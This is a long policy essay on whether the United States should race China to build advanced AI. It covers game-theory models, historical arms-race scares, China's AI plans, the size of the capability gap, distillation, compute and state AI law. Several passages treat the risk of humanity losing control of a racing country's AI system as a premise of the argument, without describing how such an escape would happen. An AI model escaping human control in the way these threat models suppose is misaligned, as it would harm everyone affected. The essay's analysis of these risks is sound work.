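Two countries each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Suppose each gets 4 if both hold back, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival races. The best choice then depends on the two remaining payoffs:

| Game | We race alone | Both race | Restraint is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | never |
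| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | p is below 1/3 |
| Chicken | 5 | −1 | p is above 1/2 |

Restraint is worth 4(1 − p), or 4 − 4p, on average in every row. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p, or 5 − 3p, which is always more. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. "They will do it anyway" adds nothing to the case for racing here, because racing would be the better choice even if the rival were certain to stop.

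In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, so each is tempted to chase a hare if he doubts that the other will stay. Racing is now worth 3 − p and restraint is worth 4 − 4p, so restraint is better whenever p is below 1/3. This game fits someone who sincerely says, "We would gladly slow down, but the rival won't." That person's choice depends on what the rival does, so good evidence that the rival had stopped should change their mind.

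In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. If p is the probability that the rival races, racing is worth 5 − 6p and restraint is worth 4 − 4p, so restraint is better when p is above 1/2. If the rival is 80% likely to race, restraint is worth 0.8 and racing only 0.2, so "they will do it anyway" is a reason not to race.

The prisoner's dilemma fits the views of people who think a lead in AI is very valuable and a close race is expensive but survivable. President Trump's talk of a winner and a loser fits this game. The stag hunt fits the views of people who value mutual restraint more than winning, because they expect leads to fade quickly or think even a lone racer runs serious risks. Chicken fits the views of people who would rather come second than have both countries cut corners, because they fear that would start a war or make the countries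 lose control of their systems.

That last belief makes sense only if the danger comes largely from the competition itself. If a Chinese system built alone would be just as likely to escape control, holding back alone wouldn't be safe either, and its payoff should also fall below 0. Chicken also gives players a reason to bluff. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so a government may declare that nothing will stop it partly to make its rival give up. If both governments do this and neither gives up, they end up with the outcome that is worst for both.

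In all three games, p is the same whatever we choose, which is what "whatever we do" means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute this assumption. They agree that supporters of racing in effect describe a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Suppose China would race 90% of the time if the United States raced and 30% of the time if it didn't. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, racing would be worth 5 − (3 × 0.9) = 2.3 and restraint 4 − (4 × 0.3) = 2.8. On these numbers, restraint is the better choice even in the game that most favours racing, provided China can see what the United States is doing and would respond to it.

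*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it added to the risk for the player who chose it. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the competition was otherwise the same. The researchers found that the level of risk affected people's choices, but so did early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. They recommend reducing competitive pressure as well as individual risk. Governments may not behave like players in a laboratory game. The experiment may also understate the temptation to choose unsafe development, since each player bore the risk of their own choices, while a country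 that builds unsafe AI endangers everyone.

### Giving up safety to win

Real competitors can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

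The sums are simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same s and one of them considers reducing it by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of another team is worth s × e, so the reduction gains it εse/µ.
3. It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and would now win with a less safe AI, which costs it ε/n.
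4. It stops reducing safety when the gain equals the cost, at s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. When e and µ both equal 1, the chance is 50% for two bitter enemies and 80% for five. If the two enemies halve their enmity, their chance of disaster falls to zero. A larger µ also helps, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. Race talk probably raises e, since it leads each side to see the other's success as a catastrophe.

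Surprisingly, information increases the risk. If the two enemies each know their own capability, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak can catch up only by taking risks. The risk is also 67% if everyone's capability is public, because the leader then picks a level of safety equal to its lead divided by e, so a narrow lead means few precautions. A leader half a point ahead of a bitter enemy chooses a safety level of one half, and a leader a full point ahead chooses complete safety.

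This supports Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, who both want a large American lead partly to allow time for safety work. But the model assumes that a leader understands the risk perfectly and has nothing else to gain, so it always uses its lead for safety. The model also assumes that teams can't inspect each other or make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to do better, and recommend building trust and merging projects, which is roughly the opposite of telling each team that the other will never stop.

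### Losing, fighting or losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would expose the United States to three dangers: the country could lose the race, it could provoke a war, and humanity could lose control of the winner's system. Arms races have always carried the first two dangers, but the third is new.

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make war more likely in several ways. Countries might hand more military decisions to AI, including decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis. Because AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, both governments could believe they would win. A government might also attack because it thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last danger, because politicians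 may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop seemingly harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China might already fight over.

As for control, they argue that a race leaves less time for alignment work and takes money and people away from it. Racing also encourages secrecy. A country might win by being the least careful, and everyone would have to live with its mistake.

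Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan to race first and then use the lead for safety work assumes a great deal. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly wouldn't guarantee freedom either, since it could help someone become a dictator at home.

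Their position looks like chicken at first, because they think a race between both countries could be worse than losing. But they also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and in chicken a country whose rival probably won't race should race. Their case for restraint therefore requires that racing alone be dangerous for America too, which they believe because a single developer can also lose control. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if it succeeds but carries a 30% risk of a disaster worth −1. Its average value is then 3.2, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. If p is the probability that China races and the other payoffs of chicken stay the same, racing is worth 3.2 − 4.2p and restraint 4 − 4p, so restraint is better however likely China is to race. This holds even if China racing alone carries the same risk, which lowers the value of holding back alone from 0 to −0.3.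 Their case is stronger if American racing makes China more likely to race, as two of the three had already argued in *Against racing to AGI*.

They don't conclude that the United States should stop, because they think a ban would be hard to verify and better algorithms might eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Their first recommendation is to share safety research, even without an agreement, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing safety research is attractive because it helps whether or not China is racing, though it would help less against a government that had a good safety method and skipped it to save time.

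### Five earlier warnings

Before AI, people warned that a rival was about to pull ahead in many other technologies. For each warning, we can ask whether the rival was building the technology, whether it got ahead, and whether that mattered.

The most famous false alarm is the missile gap. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and it soon launched two Sputnik satellites. The American defence secretary told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history of the episode (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that in early 1960 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but they had only four by then.

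The analysts had reasons for their mistake. The Soviets kept testing their first missile, the SS-6, so the analysts assumed the Soviets meant to deploy it widely. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted of mass production. Yet early in 1960 the CIA still hadn't identified a single launch site. Its analysts had already noticed the Soviets were testing more slowly than expected and had dropped the idea that they were running a crash programme. Senators grilled the agency's director for lowering its estimate of the threat. The Air Force's forecasts for later years were much higher than everyone else's.

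By September 1961, with better evidence, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) estimated only 10 to 25 long-range launchers. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50. The analysts had been right about shorter-range missiles, though. The Soviets were building mostly these, not the long-range missiles that Americans feared, and had some 250 to 300 launchers for them, most within reach of Europe.

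John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, added about $6 billion to the defence budget in 1961, partly because of a crisis over Berlin. His administration later settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In March 1963 American analysts saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to "outstrip or even match" the United States in intercontinental weapons, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). But a later estimate published by the State Department put the Soviets at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans. The Soviet build-up may have been a response to the American one, as the idea of a spiral would suggest. The Soviets may also have planned it from the start, since analysts in 1961 believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to wait for a better missile.

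James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that people could follow earlier arms races by counting weapons such as battleships or bombs, while AI has so many possible measures that someone can support any story by choosing among them carefully. American analysts overestimated even a countable weapon by a factor of at least 35, so nobody should be very confident about a rival's progress in AI.

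In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The next year Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in a popular book that Japan might take over the computer industry. The fear was reasonable, because Japanese companies were already beating American ones in memory chips. The Pentagon spent about $1 billion over a decade on a new Strategic Computing programme, and Britain put £350 million of public and private money into its own response, the Alvey programme.

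The Japanese really did spend roughly $400 million and produce working parallel computers, but these relied on specialised hardware and logic programming while ordinary commercial machines improved much faster. In 1992 the ministry offered the software for free, but few people wanted it. The project trained many researchers but gave Japan no lead in AI.

Supersonic airliners are a better test, because here the rivals got ahead. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after Pan Am took options on Concorde. Supporters said that without one the United States would lose its leadership in aviation and American airlines would buy foreign jets. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew at the end of 1968 and Concorde in early 1969. In 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion, Congress cancelled the American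 project over its cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere.

The United States lost the race to build a supersonic airliner and was better off for it. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. Concorde cost well over £1 billion to develop and flew until 2003, but only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. Boeing meanwhile dominated long-distance travel with the slower 747. Supporters of an American supersonic airliner had correctly predicted who would build one first, but they wrongly expected enough people to pay to fly so fast.

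Biological weapons are the hardest case for anyone who expects restraint to spread. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then secretly enlarged its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in 1973. By some accounts the programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

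So the Soviet Union did do it anyway, and got far ahead. Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat official, later said that his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped, so people in Moscow were making the same argument. Yet the United States doesn't seem to have lost much. It could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers had thought biological weapons of little military use to a nuclear power. In terms of the games, holding back alone scored above 0. That result depended partly on luck, because a larger leak or a war could have made the Soviet lead matter a great deal. The case also shows how much inspections matter to any agreement on AI.

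The warning about solar panels came true, and the outcome was still mixed. Around 2010 President Obama and others warned that China would dominate clean energy if the United States hesitated. In 2009 his administration had guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a Californian solar company, which went bankrupt two years later as panel prices collapsed. The tariffs that the United States imposed on Chinese panels in 2012 didn't stop China, which invested more than $50 billion in manufacturing capacity in the decade after 2011 and by 2022 had over 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of production.

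American and European manufacturers lost sales and cut jobs, and their governments now worry about depending on China for solar panels and about forced labour in Xinjiang. But the cost of panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, largely because of Chinese factories, and this saved buyers money. A panel also keeps producing electricity for decades, even if its maker stops selling to the country that installed it. A country that rented its AI from a foreign platform would have less protection against being cut off.

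The rival was building something in all five cases, so evidence that a rival is building is little help in predicting how a race will end. In three cases the rival did get ahead, as the warnings had predicted. Solar was the only case in which the lead clearly hurt the country that fell behind, and even there its consumers gained.

But these five cases were hand-picked, so they don't show that warnings of this kind are usually wrong. The missile gap and the Fifth Generation are famous largely because they were false alarms. A different list might have included Winston Churchill's warnings about German air power in the 1930s. He exaggerated some of the numbers, but Germany was building up its air force, did get ahead and went on to bomb British cities. A warning can also look mistaken afterwards because it led a country to act in time. And Aschenbrenner's main reason for thinking that even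 a short lead in AI could be decisive is that AI could design its own successor, which none of the five technologies could do.

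## Whether China is running the same race, and what a slowdown would cost

In August 2025 the Chinese government launched the AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national strategy for AI. Transformer points out that the text never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Officials want every industry to adopt AI, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's economic planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which benefited countries that had not invented them.

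The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, repeats much of AI+ and applies it to science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The plan mentions general AI in only part of one sentence. After listing AI agents, robots and other technologies to encourage, the planners promise to be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the wording deliberately cautious, because it commits the government to no date or particular method. The Chinese term for AGI can also be translated as "general artificial intelligence", which lacks the English term's connotations.

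Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In it, officials also promise a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" and feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which anyone training a frontier model would need. Later in 2026 President Xi Jinping gave his most substantive speech on AI yet, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. ChinaTalk has outlined three policies Beijing could adopt: let companies release what they like, limit dangerous models to selected users as Anthropic did with Mythos, or nationalise the industry.

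Nationalisation would be the clearest sign of a state race to AGI, but Transformer found no evidence of it in early 2026. The Chinese government had made no concerted move to take central control of the country's compute, which a state project would need. So far the evidence fits a government that wants AI used everywhere and is keeping open the option of pursuing AGI.

China is, however, competing for market share. In the plan, officials want China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" and build globally competitive clusters of digital companies. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) puts China ahead in physical AI, such as robots, and the United States ahead in AI agents and commercial software. Americans who worry about whose technology the world will use therefore do have a rival with the same goal.

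### China's own fear of falling behind

Chinese officials worry about falling behind too. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years ago the country's science policymakers mainly hoped not to be "too far behind the US". Many researchers find China's new plan more confident, but Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country that makes seven of the world's 28 smartest language models.

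China's planners begin by warning that rivalry between major countries is "more intricate and intense than ever", then promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. This resembles the American race argument, but Chinese officials use it to ask companies to rely on Chinese suppliers, while Americans use it to ask the public to accept data centres and light regulation.

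Officials have enforced this even when it limited AI companies' access to chips. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably have taken the chips. But Beijing may have reasoned that Washington could cut off the supply again at any time, which would make independence worth a delay.

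Chinese company leaders are more ambitious than the country's planners. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that after Elon Musk predicted a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model by early 2027, Zhipu's Tang Jie replied in June 2026 that it "won't take that long".

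Chinese AI labs spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. That may be a reason to expect restraint, but labs that hold back for lack of chips could speed up once they had them.

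DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes him, along with a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. If the source is right, the best-known Chinese attempt at AGI was a response to an American product, which weakens the claim that China will build AGI regardless of what the United States does.

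### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap are backward-looking. If a Chinese model released in November performs as well as an American model released in April, the gap is seven months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap matters more for policy, but estimating it requires guessing how much compute and talent China will have.

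The research group Epoch AI combines many test scores into a single index and compares the release dates of models with similar scores. On this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute compared leading open-weight Chinese models with earlier closed American ones. It put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

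Other measures make China look closer. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, April 2026) reported on a Stanford study that reached the conclusion in the title. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, later went straight to the top of a popular coding leaderboard run by Arena, a site where users compare models. But a model can match the leader at one kind of task and trail it at others.

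By December the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which explains some of the apparent growth. An 18-point gap also does not translate directly into months. The article mentions an estimate of nine months, but as a forecast of what could happen if Chinese labs can no longer copy American models.

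A gap of about seven months is a reasonable summary of the published measurements. The true gap is probably larger, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this.

### ChinaTalk's estimate

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an estimate of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and starts from four figures:

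1. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months.
2. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
3. Judging by how AI has improved with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
4. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, wins back about 6.5 of those months. That leaves a lead of 6.5, close to the measured gap.

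A sixteenfold American advantage is four doublings, each worth about 3.25 months. Distillation is worth two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Copying American models can be so valuable because American labs now make their most important improvements through expensive trial and error. They give a model a hard problem, let it try many solutions and reward the ones that work. This and other work after the initial training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to take 55% by late 2026. A Chinese lab can skip much of this work by training its model on an American model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained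 on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. Drafting covers any progress a follower makes with fewer resources by learning from the leader's models, methods and data. For example, a lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less, or use a technique that others have already shown to work. The total benefit to China is therefore probably more than 6.5 months.

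When the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy. If American labs kept building at full speed but released each model six months later, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap between released models might hardly change. The gap between the best Chinese models and the unreleased American ones could grow towards 13 months, but probably no further, since that is roughly the gap China's own compute would produce. But holding back releases isn't pacing, because the labs' private models would keep getting more capable.

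Limiting what goes into the models would slow them down and shrink the lead. If American labs gave up half their compute, they would lose one doubling, or about 3.25 months. They would lose that time only once, whereas a rule that halved the rate of progress would set them back six months every year.

IFP's figures can be used for a rough calculation of how long such a rule could last. Chinese labs can use distillation to approach the best American model but can't use it to pass that model. To pass it they would need to rely on their own resources, which on these figures would put them 13 months behind. If those resources keep growing as they do now:

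| American progress | China draws level after | China could overtake after |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 26 months | 52 months |

At half speed, for example, the United States loses half a month of its lead every month, so a lead of 6.5 months lasts 13. Dario Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work. On these figures, the United States could get an extra year by running at half speed for two years. It would lose its lead about halfway through, but it would still have far more compute and could speed up again. An extra two years would almost certainly put China ahead unless China slowed down too.

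ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and that the United States could therefore regulate without first reaching an agreement with Beijing. That seems right for a moderate slowdown, but the calculation gives much weaker support for a unilateral pause lasting several years.

### What the estimate depends on

The estimate depends heavily on the compute ratio. American companies overall have about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, compared with a ratio of 16 for the leading labs. If seven were the right figure, compute alone would predict an American lead of only about nine months. Distillation would then explain about two months of Chinese progress, and an American slowdown would do little to slow China.

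IFP's figure for distillation also rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Other estimates are similar but vary a good deal. Hindustan Times reports that researchers put the gap at three to six months, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates it could almost double without distillation. That is the same proportional increase as in IFP's figure, but the lead is smaller.

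Chinese labs have made important discoveries about using chips efficiently, but these may not fully explain why they do well, because labs with more compute can adopt the same discoveries and run more experiments. Ideas also spread without distillation. In Epoch AI's example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it, and a slower leader would provide fewer such demonstrations.

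American companies are now trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Neither defence is complete. A developer who uses Claude to write software can still see each file it edits and each test it runs, and Chinese labs can train on those actions.

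If the defences work, they will also weaken the case that a slowdown is safe. China would first fall further behind, perhaps by as much as 13 months. After that its progress would depend much less on American models, so delaying an American model would no longer delay a Chinese one. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat that pulls them. Stopping distillation may persuade China to develop models without relying on American ones. Amodei wants both to stop distillation and to slow down. The larger lead would give him more time, but he could count less on China slowing down with him.

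Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other firms' models, and accepted that this decision was making it fall behind for now. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leaders. The Information gave another reason, that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

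The calculation is least reliable if AI systems begin to do most AI research. A lab that held back from automating its research might then fall behind much faster than past trends suggest. Researchers at Chinese labs think such automation may require sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. If so, that would be a reason to take ByteDance's approach.

This uncertainty matters little for modest safety rules. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, supporters of such rules mostly ask the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. If these duties used as much as 2% of the labs' compute, America's lead over China would shrink by about three days.

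### Power, chips and buildings

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and supporters of fast construction often cite this as a reason to hurry. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian gives several reasons not to read too much into the comparison. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and the country has less electricity per person than the United States. Most importantly, China lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn its electricity into useful compute, although cheap power does help it run less efficient chips.

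China's shortage of chips is severe. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year and otherwise relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI finds that Chinese hardware is catching up but still trails in how fast chips can exchange data, which matters when thousands of them train one model. Huawei's network for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

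China narrows the gap with rented foreign compute, which IFP estimates supplies nearly a quarter of its total, and smuggled chips, which supply a further fifth. If China lost both without replacing them, the American compute advantage would rise from 16 times to about 29 times, adding nearly three months to the American lead. The United States has recently made renting much harder, and Tencent's president has warned that the company will train its models more slowly as a result.

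The United States has more or less the opposite problem. Its companies can buy the best chips, but they wait years for power lines and permits. More data centres would help them keep their lead if buildings and electricity are scarcer than chips, but if chips are scarcer, a new data centre would only use chips that would have gone to another one. Both shortages seem to be real. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet customer demand this year or next, and 80,000 Hours blames a shortage of chips.

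The United States leads the world in data centre construction, while China adds generating capacity much faster. A country needs chips, electricity and buildings together, so neither gigawatts nor the number of data centres is a good measure of who is ahead.

### East Data, West Computing

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang cites China's 2022 East Data, West Computing project as a warning. The project has eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Four of the hubs are in the poorer inland regions where planners hoped to send work from the eastern cities: Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

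Distance matters little for jobs that can wait, such as storing records or training a model overnight, but a great deal for chatbots and payments. Zhang explains that this is partly why many of the data centres run well below capacity.

In the new Five-Year Plan, officials call for "orderly development" and want only suitable regions to expand, and to do so "moderately", for work that needs quick responses. They promise a national platform to monitor computing power and match it with demand, and they encourage government agencies to buy or lease computing services. They are at least partly trying to find users for the computing power China already has. But they also want studies of much larger clusters, so they are still interested in building.

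China has idle data centres while its leading AI companies complain that they are short of compute. Both can be true because an AI company needs advanced chips linked by fast networks, and a half-empty data centre in Gansu may have neither. Bloomberg reported that Southeast Asia also had more computing capacity than it could use after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers.

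China's programme left data centres empty, which shows that a government can win a contest to build them and gain little AI from it. American data centres won't necessarily be empty too, because American developers have better access to chips and mostly build for customers who are already waiting.

### What one site is worth

People who defend a particular data centre often describe what the United States would lose without any data centres. American compute as a whole is worth a great deal. If American capacity stood still while China's doubled every year, the American advantage would fall from 16 times China's capacity to eight times after one year and four times after two. By then, the lead that compute alone could support would have dropped from 13 months to 6.5.

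A single data centre would have a far smaller effect. If it added 1% to the compute of the leading American labs, it would extend their lead by about a day and a half, based on IFP's relation. A huge project that added 10% would extend it by about two weeks. Even these figures assume that the compute would otherwise never exist, though a developer who loses one site usually looks for another. They also assume that the data centre would serve frontier labs rather than, for example, a bank's payment system.

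If a hundred counties each reasoned that their own site was worth only a day or so of national lead, and all refused, the country would lose months. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how many other places refuse. A very large site may also be worth more than its share of the total if it can host a training run that smaller sites can't. Still, a county can reasonably compare the few days of lead normally at stake with decades of noise, water use and tax revenue.

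### Observations that would settle the matter

Several of the disputed points should become clearer within a year or two:

- **The gap after the crackdown on distillation.** If IFP is right, Chinese models should fall from about seven months behind towards 13. If they stay at seven while the defences hold and their supply of chips doesn't grow, distillation mattered less than IFP thinks, and a slower America would do less to slow China. New limits on chips complicate the test, because they could widen the gap by themselves.
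- **ByteDance's progress.** It has given up distillation while some of its competitors have not. If its models fall further behind theirs and then stay behind, the dependence is real. If it catches up, Chinese companies can advance without American models to copy.
- **What happens after an American delay.** A six-week pause at one company is too short to notice in a gap that has ranged from four months to 14. A delay of six months across the leading American labs would be a much better test, especially if Chinese releases slowed about half a year later.
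- **What Beijing does with its chips.** If it builds the giant clusters it is studying, reserves them for one or two labs and allows unlimited imports of American chips, it is probably racing to AGI. If it keeps telling companies to wait for Chinese chips, it probably cares more about independence.
- **How full new American data centres are.** If they open with chips installed and customers waiting, power and permits were holding the labs back. If buildings stand ready while companies wait for chips, approving more of them will add little to the lead.

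## What the argument has changed in law and policy

Legislators and officials have had to act before anyone knows how long the American lead will last or what harm a slowdown would do. Since 2022 they have heard the race argument in debates over chip exports, safety rules, state laws and building permits. Its influence is hard to trace because the people who make it often want the same decision for other reasons too.

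### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that federal policy should protect America's edge in AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California.

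Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which is reason enough for a governor to be cautious regardless of what China does.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. DeepSeek's R1 had come out in the meantime and made the race look closer, so if fear of China had decided the veto, he should have been more reluctant the second time. The lighter burden on companies probably mattered more to him.

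### The attempts to override state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records supporters' warnings that the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz proposed withholding federal money from states that enforced AI laws. Senators voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

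The vote count exaggerates opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn, who proposed the amendment that removed the ban, wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians until Congress did so. She could hold that position without disputing the danger from China, and senators gave other concerns more weight than the race argument.

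A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads a civil liberties group, objects that a president has no power to cancel state law.

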